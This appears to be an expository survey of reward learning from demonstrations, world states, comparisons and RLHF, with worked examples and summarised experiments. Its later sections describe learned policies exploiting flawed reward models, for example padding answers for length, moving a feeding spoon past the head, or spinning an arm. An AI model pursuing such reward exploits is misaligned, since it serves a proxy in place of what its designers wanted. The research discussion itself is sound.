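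A learner can also mistake false beliefs for unusual tastes. Suppose a driver takes a tunnel worth 5 to her and avoids a bridge worth 10 if open and nothing if closed. Her choice is rational if she thinks the bridge is open less than half the time. If the bridge is actually open 90% of the time and the learner assumes that she knows this, the learner will conclude that an open bridge is worth at most about 5.6 to her.

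Economists try to estimate such beliefs together with preferences. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the unknowns are the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to. The models still assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, so the planner can vary only in a few respects. Some data also fit more than one combination of the unknowns. The driver may take the tunnel every day because she dislikes the bridge or because she thinks it is unlikely to be open. Her reaction to a sign saying "bridge open" would help to distinguish these explanations.

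### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a planner that minimizes a negated reward can also be consistent across environments, so they tested two additional assumptions.

One assumption was that the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It could then train a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards, and use the trained network to infer the rewards in other tasks. The other assumption was that the person is close to rational. Under this assumption, the learner first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

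The demonstrators were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal and the other five were biased: two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The researchers also tested a noisy version of each. They gave every method 8,000 demonstrations, planned optimally with the reward it inferred, and measured the true reward this plan earned as a share of the highest possible. The table averages the results over the six agents without noise and the six with it.

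| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the planner from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator, with exact planning | 96% | 48% |

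Learning the planner was the safer choice when the learner didn't know whether the demonstrator was noisy. But without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six agents were biased. The last row replaces the neural network with an exact planning calculation, and shows how much the network's approximations reduce performance. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, at least until better networks exist.

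The learner without the near-rational start illustrates the impossibility result. When the researchers moved the walls and asked each method to predict an optimal agent's next action, this learner was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner with that start. It predicted behaviour better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a learner has correctly separated what the demonstrator wants from the mistakes it makes.

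Real people would be harder to learn from. They may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that they always plan in the same way, and they are unlikely to provide 8,000 demonstrations.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any practical model of a person will contain errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fully accurate model would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The key question is whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

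*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the learner's model of people can cause a large error in the reward it infers. Suppose that people choose a point between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know which end they prefer. Its model is almost perfect, except that people who prefer 0 are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a point in one extremely narrow interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose a point there, so the model's overall error is tiny. But choosing such a point is overwhelming evidence that a person prefers 0, and the learner infers that they prefer 1.

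This quirk is contrived, because it affects exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. Hong and colleagues therefore also look for conditions that exclude it. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the true reward, θ̃ the learner's estimate, and D the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D.

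The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the reward varies. The bound requires the person's behaviour and the model to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla. Even a simple navigation problem in the paper violates this condition. The bound also assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, so it doesn't cover the ambiguity that remains even when the demonstrator is rational.

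The bound shows that better models help, but it may be too loose to guarantee much. For short-sighted people, the paper limits D by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the one in the model. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit is 50. A divergence of only 1.6 is already enough to separate someone who always takes the same action from a model that picks evenly among five.

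The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards, and small errors in the learner's model of them led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play, and its estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model less like an expert and more like these players. But the learner had to estimate only one number, and a reward with hundreds of unknowns would leave far more room for error.

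Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They analysed the standard models of behaviour, including optimality and maximum causal entropy, and concluded that very mild errors in a model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with the other paper's positive result, which holds only under extra conditions. A learner usually can't check those conditions, because that would require knowing how the person would behave if they wanted something else.

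### Several imperfect demonstrators

A learner can avoid modelling the person's mistakes in detail if it knows roughly how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a limit εₖ on how far they fall short of the best policy. A reward r stays in the feasible set only if, for every demonstrator,

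(best possible value under r) − (value of demonstrator k's behaviour under r) ≤ εₖ.

Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise a limit such as 0.1 would have no fixed meaning. In the ice cream example, let chocolate be worth x and vanilla 1 − x. If choosing chocolate is at most 0.1 worse than the best choice, x must be at least 0.45. This excludes someone who hates chocolate but perversely chooses it, but not someone who is indifferent (x = 0.5).

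Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy, such as acting at random, that they assume is much worse. They pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over this baseline. In the example, that is x = 1. The baseline substitutes for negative evidence by giving the learner an example of bad behaviour.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. Even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, the set can provably come close to the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, provided every seriously wrong reward would push at least one demonstrator over their limit. Tight limits and demonstrators with different skills make this more likely.

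One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, so lower numbers are better. With one demonstrator, the new method scored 0.389 and a maximum entropy method scored 0.564. With all 20, the new method improved to 0.043, while the maximum entropy method stayed at 0.550. Since 19 of the 20 demonstrators didn't know about any given portal, a learner that treats frequent behaviour as desirable wrongly infers that they preferred not to use it.

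The same thing happened with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which learned to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could correctly use only one of five tools, such as addition or division, and made a dummy call whenever a problem needed a different tool. When trained on all five demonstrators with the new method, the model ranked a perfect solution above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. With the maximum entropy method, it did so 32% of the time on average across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

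The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. Setting the chocolate eater's limit at 0.1, for example, already assumes that she doesn't hate chocolate. A limit that is too low may exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs, but that check needs an independent measure of success, which the demonstrations don't provide.

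## Reading preferences from an intact vase and other indirect evidence

A robot that arrives in a new house has not seen anyone act there, but it can see the effects of people's earlier actions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat such a scene as the end of a demonstration whose earlier part is missing. In their main example, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is unbroken, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time.

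### Adding up the possible pasts

The robot doesn't know what Alice did. For each candidate reward θ, it therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that would have produced the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), over all pasts τ that end in s₀.

The probability of each past comes from the maximum causal entropy model, in which Alice tends to choose better routes. The robot looks for the reward that makes the present state most probable, with a prior that favours small weights.

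Suppose that Alice can cross the room in three ways. The direct route knocks over the vase, and the two routes around it each take 1 extra unit of effort. If she doesn't care about the vase, the three routes have weights of 1, e⁻¹ and e⁻¹, so the probability that she leaves it intact is 0.74/1.74, or 42%. If breaking it would be as bad to her as 5 units of effort, the probability is 99%. A broken vase stays broken, so after several crossings it is intact only if she went around it every time.

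| Crossings so far | Vase intact if she doesn't care | Vase intact if she cares | Evidence that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 99% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 96% | 70 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 91% | 4,900 to 1 |

Suppose the vase were instead in a far corner, and a route past it had a reward 10 units lower than the direct one. An Alice who doesn't care about the vase would still leave it intact through ten crossings with a probability of 99.95%. The evidence that she cares would fall to 1.0005 to 1, and a thousand crossings would raise it only to about 1.05 to 1.

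The vase in the middle of the room could also be intact because the woman likes carpets. If one of the ways around the vase crosses a carpet, a woman who prefers carpet by 5 units and doesn't care about vases would leave it intact through ten crossings of the room about 84% of the time. Her preference for carpet therefore explains the intact vase almost as well as caring about the vase would. To choose between the two explanations, the robot needs a prior or has to check how worn the carpet is.

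### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulated grid worlds. The robot added the reward it had inferred to the reward it had been told to pursue, with an adjustable weight. They compared this robot with one that pursued only the reward it had been given, and with two that avoided side effects without inferring what Alice wanted. One was penalised for every change to the features of the scene, and the other for actions that put more states out of reach than doing nothing would have.

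| Test | Instructions only | Penalise changes | Penalise lost options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Depends on the penalty | Depends on the penalty | Succeeds |
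| Batteries, partial instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot that penalised changes broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, and began to pick more. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was running. The robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, since either would explain the missing battery, but it still behaved correctly.

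The robot broke the distant vase, as the calculation above suggests. But when the researchers no longer told it where Alice had started, it correctly spared the vase, because it had to consider that she might have come from the purple door. She hadn't, but her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, almost any reward could explain the scene, so it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what she wants done. For example, it would infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 time steps didn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues found that when the assumed length was wrong, performance fell towards that of a robot with only its instructions, so the inference did no harm.

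Assuming too long a past may do more harm than that result suggests, because Alice really did care about the vases in these tests. If she had instead crossed the room once and missed a worthless vase by luck, which happens 42% of the time in the example, a robot that assumed ten crossings would treat the intact vase as 4,900-to-1 evidence that she cared about it.

The method also needed hand-written features and a complete model of how each room works. And people value some things they did nothing to create. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

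### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring such evidence under one formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice c from a set of alternatives C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each alternative into robot behaviour, because a reward can score a path across the room but not the press of a button. The probability of the choice under a reward r is

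P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over all c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If ψ gives a mixture of paths, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

| Signal | Set of alternatives | What each alternative stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
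| Switching the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned path |
| State left behind | Every state the person could have produced | An even mixture of the pasts that lead to that state |

The last row differs slightly from the calculation that Shah and colleagues use. They add up the probabilities of the pasts, while the last row averages the rewards of the pasts before computing probabilities, so having more ways to spare the vase no longer makes its survival more likely. If an Alice who doesn't care about the vase crosses once, the two ways around it average −1 and the direct way earns 0. The intact vase then gets a probability of 27%, compared with 42% under their method.

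As in the maximum entropy model, the negative evidence comes from the denominator, which here covers whatever alternatives the robot assumes the person had. Suppose the household robot is about to roll across the rug with the cup, and its owner switches it off. Delivering the cup is worth 5 units, and standing still is worth nothing. If her only alternatives were those in the table and she chose well, the penalty for crossing the rug must be more than 5. Her own one-step detour showed only that it is more than 1. But she may have meant to carry the cup the rest of the way herself, so that switching the robot off only added a short walk. The robot would then have greatly overestimated how much she minds it crossing the rug.

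What a person chooses to say is also indirect evidence of what she wants. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still all day. But if the speaker had wanted that, she could have told it to stand still, so a robot that considers this alternative instruction will keep moving.

### Alternatives the person never had

The robot doesn't see the set of alternatives a person chose from when giving a demonstration or making a purchase, so it can easily assume the wrong set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack nearby that contains more peanuts.

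Suppose the robot compares two hypotheses, that she values the cheap pack 2 units more and that she values the flashy one 2 units more. If it thinks she saw both, each purchase of the flashy pack favours the second hypothesis by e², or 7.4 to 1, and three purchases favour it by about 400 to 1. If it knows she saw only the flashy pack, her purchases are certain under either hypothesis, so they don't favour either one.

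In the experiments, simulated people demonstrated routes through grid worlds containing lava. One person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those was long and touched lava. The robot's model of her options also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot therefore inferred that she preferred her route to that one, and it learned a badly wrong reward.

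Some mistakes about the alternatives were harmless. Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the person would have made the same choice from the real set as from the one the robot assumed, and the robot is as likely to overestimate the set as to underestimate it by the same options. In randomised tests, the typical error did not change the robot's behaviour. The worst results came when the best option was unavailable to the person and each set contained options missing from the other. The person's choice could then be the worst one in the robot's assumed set, so the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

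### A written reward that never met lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward function written down by a designer is only evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet dirt and grass on its way to a target. She writes a reward that works well on a training map with both terrains, but the robot later encounters lava.

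Let w be the true weights on the terrains and w̃ the weights she wrote. The robot plans with w̃ on the training map, and φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain it then covers. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she likes:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same expression for every reward she could have written. The training map contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The true weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and therefore cancels. After reading the written reward, the robot should believe exactly what it believed about lava before, even if the designer wrote a zero next to it.

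The robot's next move depends on how it handles the uncertainty. Suppose its prior gives equal weight to every value for lava between −10 and 10, and driving through one lava square would save two steps. The average value is zero, so a robot that plans with the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its reward under the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions, so it goes around.

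This approach reliably kept the robot out of lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also helped when each square was described only by 50 raw measurements and nobody had defined lava. Results were worse when the designer based her reward on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target.

A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't test will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. An option's worst case also depends on the reference point the robot scores it against. If the reference point is itself one of the options, that option scores zero under every hypothesis and looks safe. The robot will then choose a different option only if that option scores higher under every hypothesis. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour on the training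 map, but they expected the right one to vary with the situation.

With more training maps, the evidence leaves less of the reward undetermined. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as separate observations. One map with lava would be enough for the designer's view of lava to affect the inferred reward.

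### Showing and doing

Alice wasn't trying to tell the robot anything by walking around the vase. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may act differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks a demonstration τ according to how strongly it would convince an observer of the true reward R:

P(τ | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | τ)^α.

A larger α means a more careful teacher. To teach "even numbers", a careful teacher would choose 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2, although random draws from the even numbers would produce either list equally often. Assuming a careful teacher goes further than strong sampling, which assumes only that the examples come from the true concept.

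In one experiment, 60 people crossed a grid whose orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or costly. Half played only to earn points. The other half acted as teachers, knowing that a second person would watch their route and then play on a different grid. The teachers walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth across them. They returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only playing. Because the teachers walked on every safe colour, their avoidance of the remaining colours was much stronger evidence that those colours were costly. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the other participants' routes.

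A robot could learn even more if it knew that the person was teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the robot is wrong about this. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to infer whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't trying to teach is equally likely to take either surface, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

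The robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then watches a person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it now gives the grass a one in three chance of being allowed. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. When she really is teaching, the first assumption leaves the robot too unsure, but its best guess is right. When she is just walking and the grass is allowed, half of her walks will leave a robot that makes the second assumption wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden.

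Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let U be the payoff for each combination. Then

U(teacher, robot assumes teaching) ≥ U(teacher, robot assumes acting) ≥ U(actor, robot assumes acting) ≥ U(actor, robot assumes teaching).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds if people who try to teach a robot that doesn't expect teaching do at least as well as people who don't try to teach it. When all three hold, mistaking a teacher for an actor is never worse than mistaking an actor for a teacher.

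Under this ranking, a robot that assumes the human is acting rather than teaching has the better worst case, but that doesn't settle which assumption it should make. For example, the payoffs could be 100, 60, 59 and 58. A robot that assumes teaching would then get 40 more than one that assumes acting if the human is teaching, and only 1 less if the human is acting.

The data give a stronger reason to use the simpler assumption that people are acting, not teaching. Milli and Dragan applied both robots to the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. The robot that assumed teaching did worse with people who were merely playing, as expected, and slightly worse with the teachers, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Variation among the teachers may be part of the reason. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the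 acting model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. In simulations with such a mixture of teachers, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90% but was still higher than the other robot's, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a mixed model, which predicted the teachers' routes much better, didn't improve its guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two possible goals and nine observed actions. One model makes the actions four times as likely as another does, but gives the correct goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with the other's 14.8%. The first model is better at predicting actions that already reveal the goal, but worse at predicting the ambiguous ones.

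### Combining kinds of feedback

A learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Jeon and colleagues also let the robot choose which kind of feedback to request. In their simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the multiplication to neural networks. One network estimates the reward and its uncertainty, and is trained on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. Each kind of feedback gives only partial information about the reward. For example, a rating puts a path in a category without giving its exact value, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better. In the paper's benchmarks, the combined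 estimate beat estimates from a single kind of feedback and led to policies that were more robust to changes in the environment.

In their model of stopping, the absence of a stop is also evidence. At each step, the probability that the supervisor intervenes rises with the total loss from the robot's recent mistakes. Suppose every step is 1 unit worse than the best available, earlier mistakes count in full, and the supervisor's strictness is 0.1. The chance of no stop in the first ten steps is then exp(−0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 10)), or about 1 in 245. Ten steps without a stop are therefore good evidence that the robot is doing better than that, provided the supervisor is watching.

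These results come from simulated feedback, as do the demonstrations and corrections in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). That paper's procedure runs several expert models from the same situation and uses the best result only if it beats the original behaviour. Real supervisors don't search so thoroughly. One misread signal can also outweigh the others, because the probabilities multiply. The three peanut purchases, which together favour the wrong hypothesis by 400 to 1, would outweigh two correctly interpreted choices at 7.4 to 1 each.

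The signals may not be independent either. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who can give several kinds of feedback also chooses among them. If an owner switches the robot off instead of steering it around the rug, her choice may indicate how urgently she wanted it to stop.

Combining signals helps most when they compare different things. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons between paths leaves less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections, because the comparisons can involve paths that start in different places. A demonstration shows only that a path is at least as good as others from the same starting point, and a correction compares two paths that also share a start.

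In the driver example, the true reward gave 10 for crossing the bridge and 5 for the tunnel, while the shaped reward moved the bridge's value to the turn before it. The driver's choices at the fork would be the same under both rewards, so they can't distinguish the two. But someone could ask her whether she would rather start at the bridge and cross it or start at the tunnel and drive through. The bridge is better by 10 to 5 under the true reward, and the tunnel is better by 5 to 0 under the shaped one, so a reliable answer would rule out one of them.

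## Learning a reward from comparisons, with and without the losing answer

People can usually say whether they would rather take the bridge or the tunnel, even if they couldn't give either route a numerical score. Developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

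In the running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking the latest sources. The person prefers the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The recorded choice doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### From choices to scores

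A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 unit gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 units gives it 88%. This is the formula Jeon and colleagues use for any set of alternatives, applied to two.

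Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model assigns probability P to the person's choice, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each with a strength of 1 − P. That strength is 0.12 if the winner's score was already 2 units higher than the loser's, and 0.88 if it was 2 units lower.

Each pair therefore includes a rejected answer, which a demonstration lacks, but it gives negative evidence only about that answer. A driver's demonstration counted against every route she didn't take, whereas the Bradley-Terry denominator covers only the two answers in the pair. A third answer's score changes only if the network represents it similarly to one of them. The evidence is also relative, since both answers may be good or both may be bad.

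### From scores to a policy

The developers then train the language model, now called the policy π, to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier version, π_ref. It maximises

(average of r(x, y)) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the divergence between the two policies and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The best policy under this objective is

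π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the old policy gave some answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 5 units above all the others. With β = 1, the new policy gives that answer 60% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 99.6% of the time. If the high score is an error, the new policy usually makes a mistake that the old policy rarely made.

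The formula can also run backwards, from a policy to the reward it is best for:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses this cancellation to train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

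Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine a constant added to all of that prompt's scores, because the constant cancels. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer to another changes no predicted choice. The unknown constant is harmless if the policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it was given, but it matters if someone uses the score as an absolute standard, for example to withhold any answer that scores below zero.

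As with demonstrations, comparisons show how much better one option is only if people are inconsistent. If 88% of people choose A over B, the formula implies that A is better by 2 units, but if everybody chooses A, the difference could be 10 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward completely, except for transitions that can't happen. Comparisons without noise determine little more than the order of the options. If people only compare complete routes from the usual starting points, potential shaping remains undetermined as well.

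The result for noisy comparisons assumes that the learner sees every pair many times and that people's errors follow the logistic formula exactly. Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the usual training procedure turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label.

### Three cases where the standard model fails

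In robotics, people often compare short clips of behaviour, called *segments*. The standard model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total reward collected within each segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that in three cases this model can fail to recover even the optimal policy, despite unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model assumes.

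In the first case, the person chooses without error. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins 11 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but if winning were worth 9, the safe action would be better. With either value, the person prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, so these choices don't show which value is correct. If she made logistic errors, her error rate would distinguish the two values, but measuring it would take many comparisons. She would choose the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning were worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. It would be easier to ask her whether she prefers the safe action to an even chance of winning or losing.

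The second case is a task whose length depends on what the agent does. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of -1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no preference changes. But each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

In the third case, each clip is a single step, so the discount factor can't be inferred from the choices. Suppose one action earns 1 unit now, and another earns nothing now but leads to 2 units on the next step. The second is better with a discount factor of 0.9 (1.8 against 1), and the first is better with 0.4 (1 against 0.8), but one-step comparisons would be the same in both cases. The best-known language model applications treat a whole answer as one step. This is harmless when each prompt is independent, but it would matter for a policy that has to plan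 a long conversation.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the value lost by the actions in the clip. On the grid with a reward of −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The steps towards the goal have no regret, and most people would surely prefer them. If people do choose by regret, the learner can recover a reward with the right optimal policies in all three cases. In a delivery game with preferences from online workers, the regret model predicted choices better than the standard model and tended to produce better policies.

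The regret model requires people to be able to recognise the best action, and its guarantee covers only the environment in which they made the comparisons. Potential shaping leaves every regret unchanged. Someone who judges by regret would have no preference between a clip in which the driver starts at the bridge and crosses it and one in which the driver starts at the tunnel and goes through it, because neither contains a mistake. The question can therefore distinguish the driver's true reward from the shaped one only if people judge by the reward collected in each clip.

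### Accurate, or merely long

Suppose now that one answer in every pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and that people choose it 88% of the time. The learner models the reward as a weighted sum of accuracy and length. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Predicted preference in the training pairs | Chance that a long, inaccurate answer beats a short, accurate one | Score for 10 units of padding |
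|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% | 10 |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 88% | 20 |

More pairs of the same kind won't distinguish the three rewards, and neither will testing on held-out pairs or applying the size principle, because each choice has the same probability under all three. The result therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias. A common one is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the first and last rows and 2 for the middle one. The learner then chooses (1, 1), which ranks ten units of padding above any accurate answer of normal length. A preference for using few features would rule out (1, 1) but wouldn't decide between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

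Comparing two equally accurate answers, one of which is a unit longer, distinguishes the three rewards. The first reward predicts an even split, the second predicts that 73% of people will prefer the longer answer, and the third predicts 88%. If ten people split five to five, the result favours the first reward over the second by 3.3 to 1 and over the third by 77 to 1.

### Rewards that pass every test and fail in use

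In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for this failure in three simulated robot tasks. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding noise to an expert's actions, labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward, and trained a reward network on the labels. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

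| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one. The failing policy had learned behavior that the reward scored highly, so poor training doesn't explain the gap.

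The feeding robot is the clearest example. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the network learned to reward lower values of the spoon's position minus the mouth's. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but behind the head the distance grows again while the difference keeps falling. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and past it. A few comparisons involving a spoon behind the head would have exposed the mistake, but the recordings contained almost none.

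The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rewarded fast joint movement, which is not part of the true reward. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant features from the network's input, and it worsened as they left more of them in. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout, and sometimes rose while the policy got worse.

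A designer can remove irrelevant features only if they know which ones are irrelevant. Tien and colleagues also recommend wider coverage and repeated rounds of questions, so that people can judge the policy's new behavior.

### Length and ensembles

Language models have the same problem with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that in three settings, most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the benefits of training on human preferences. They traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

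One early remedy was to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) showed that a policy that improved under one reward model did not improve under another trained on the same comparisons, so the comparisons left much of the reward undetermined. Ensembles reduced the problem, particularly when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. They didn't remove it, because all the members made similar errors on some answers.

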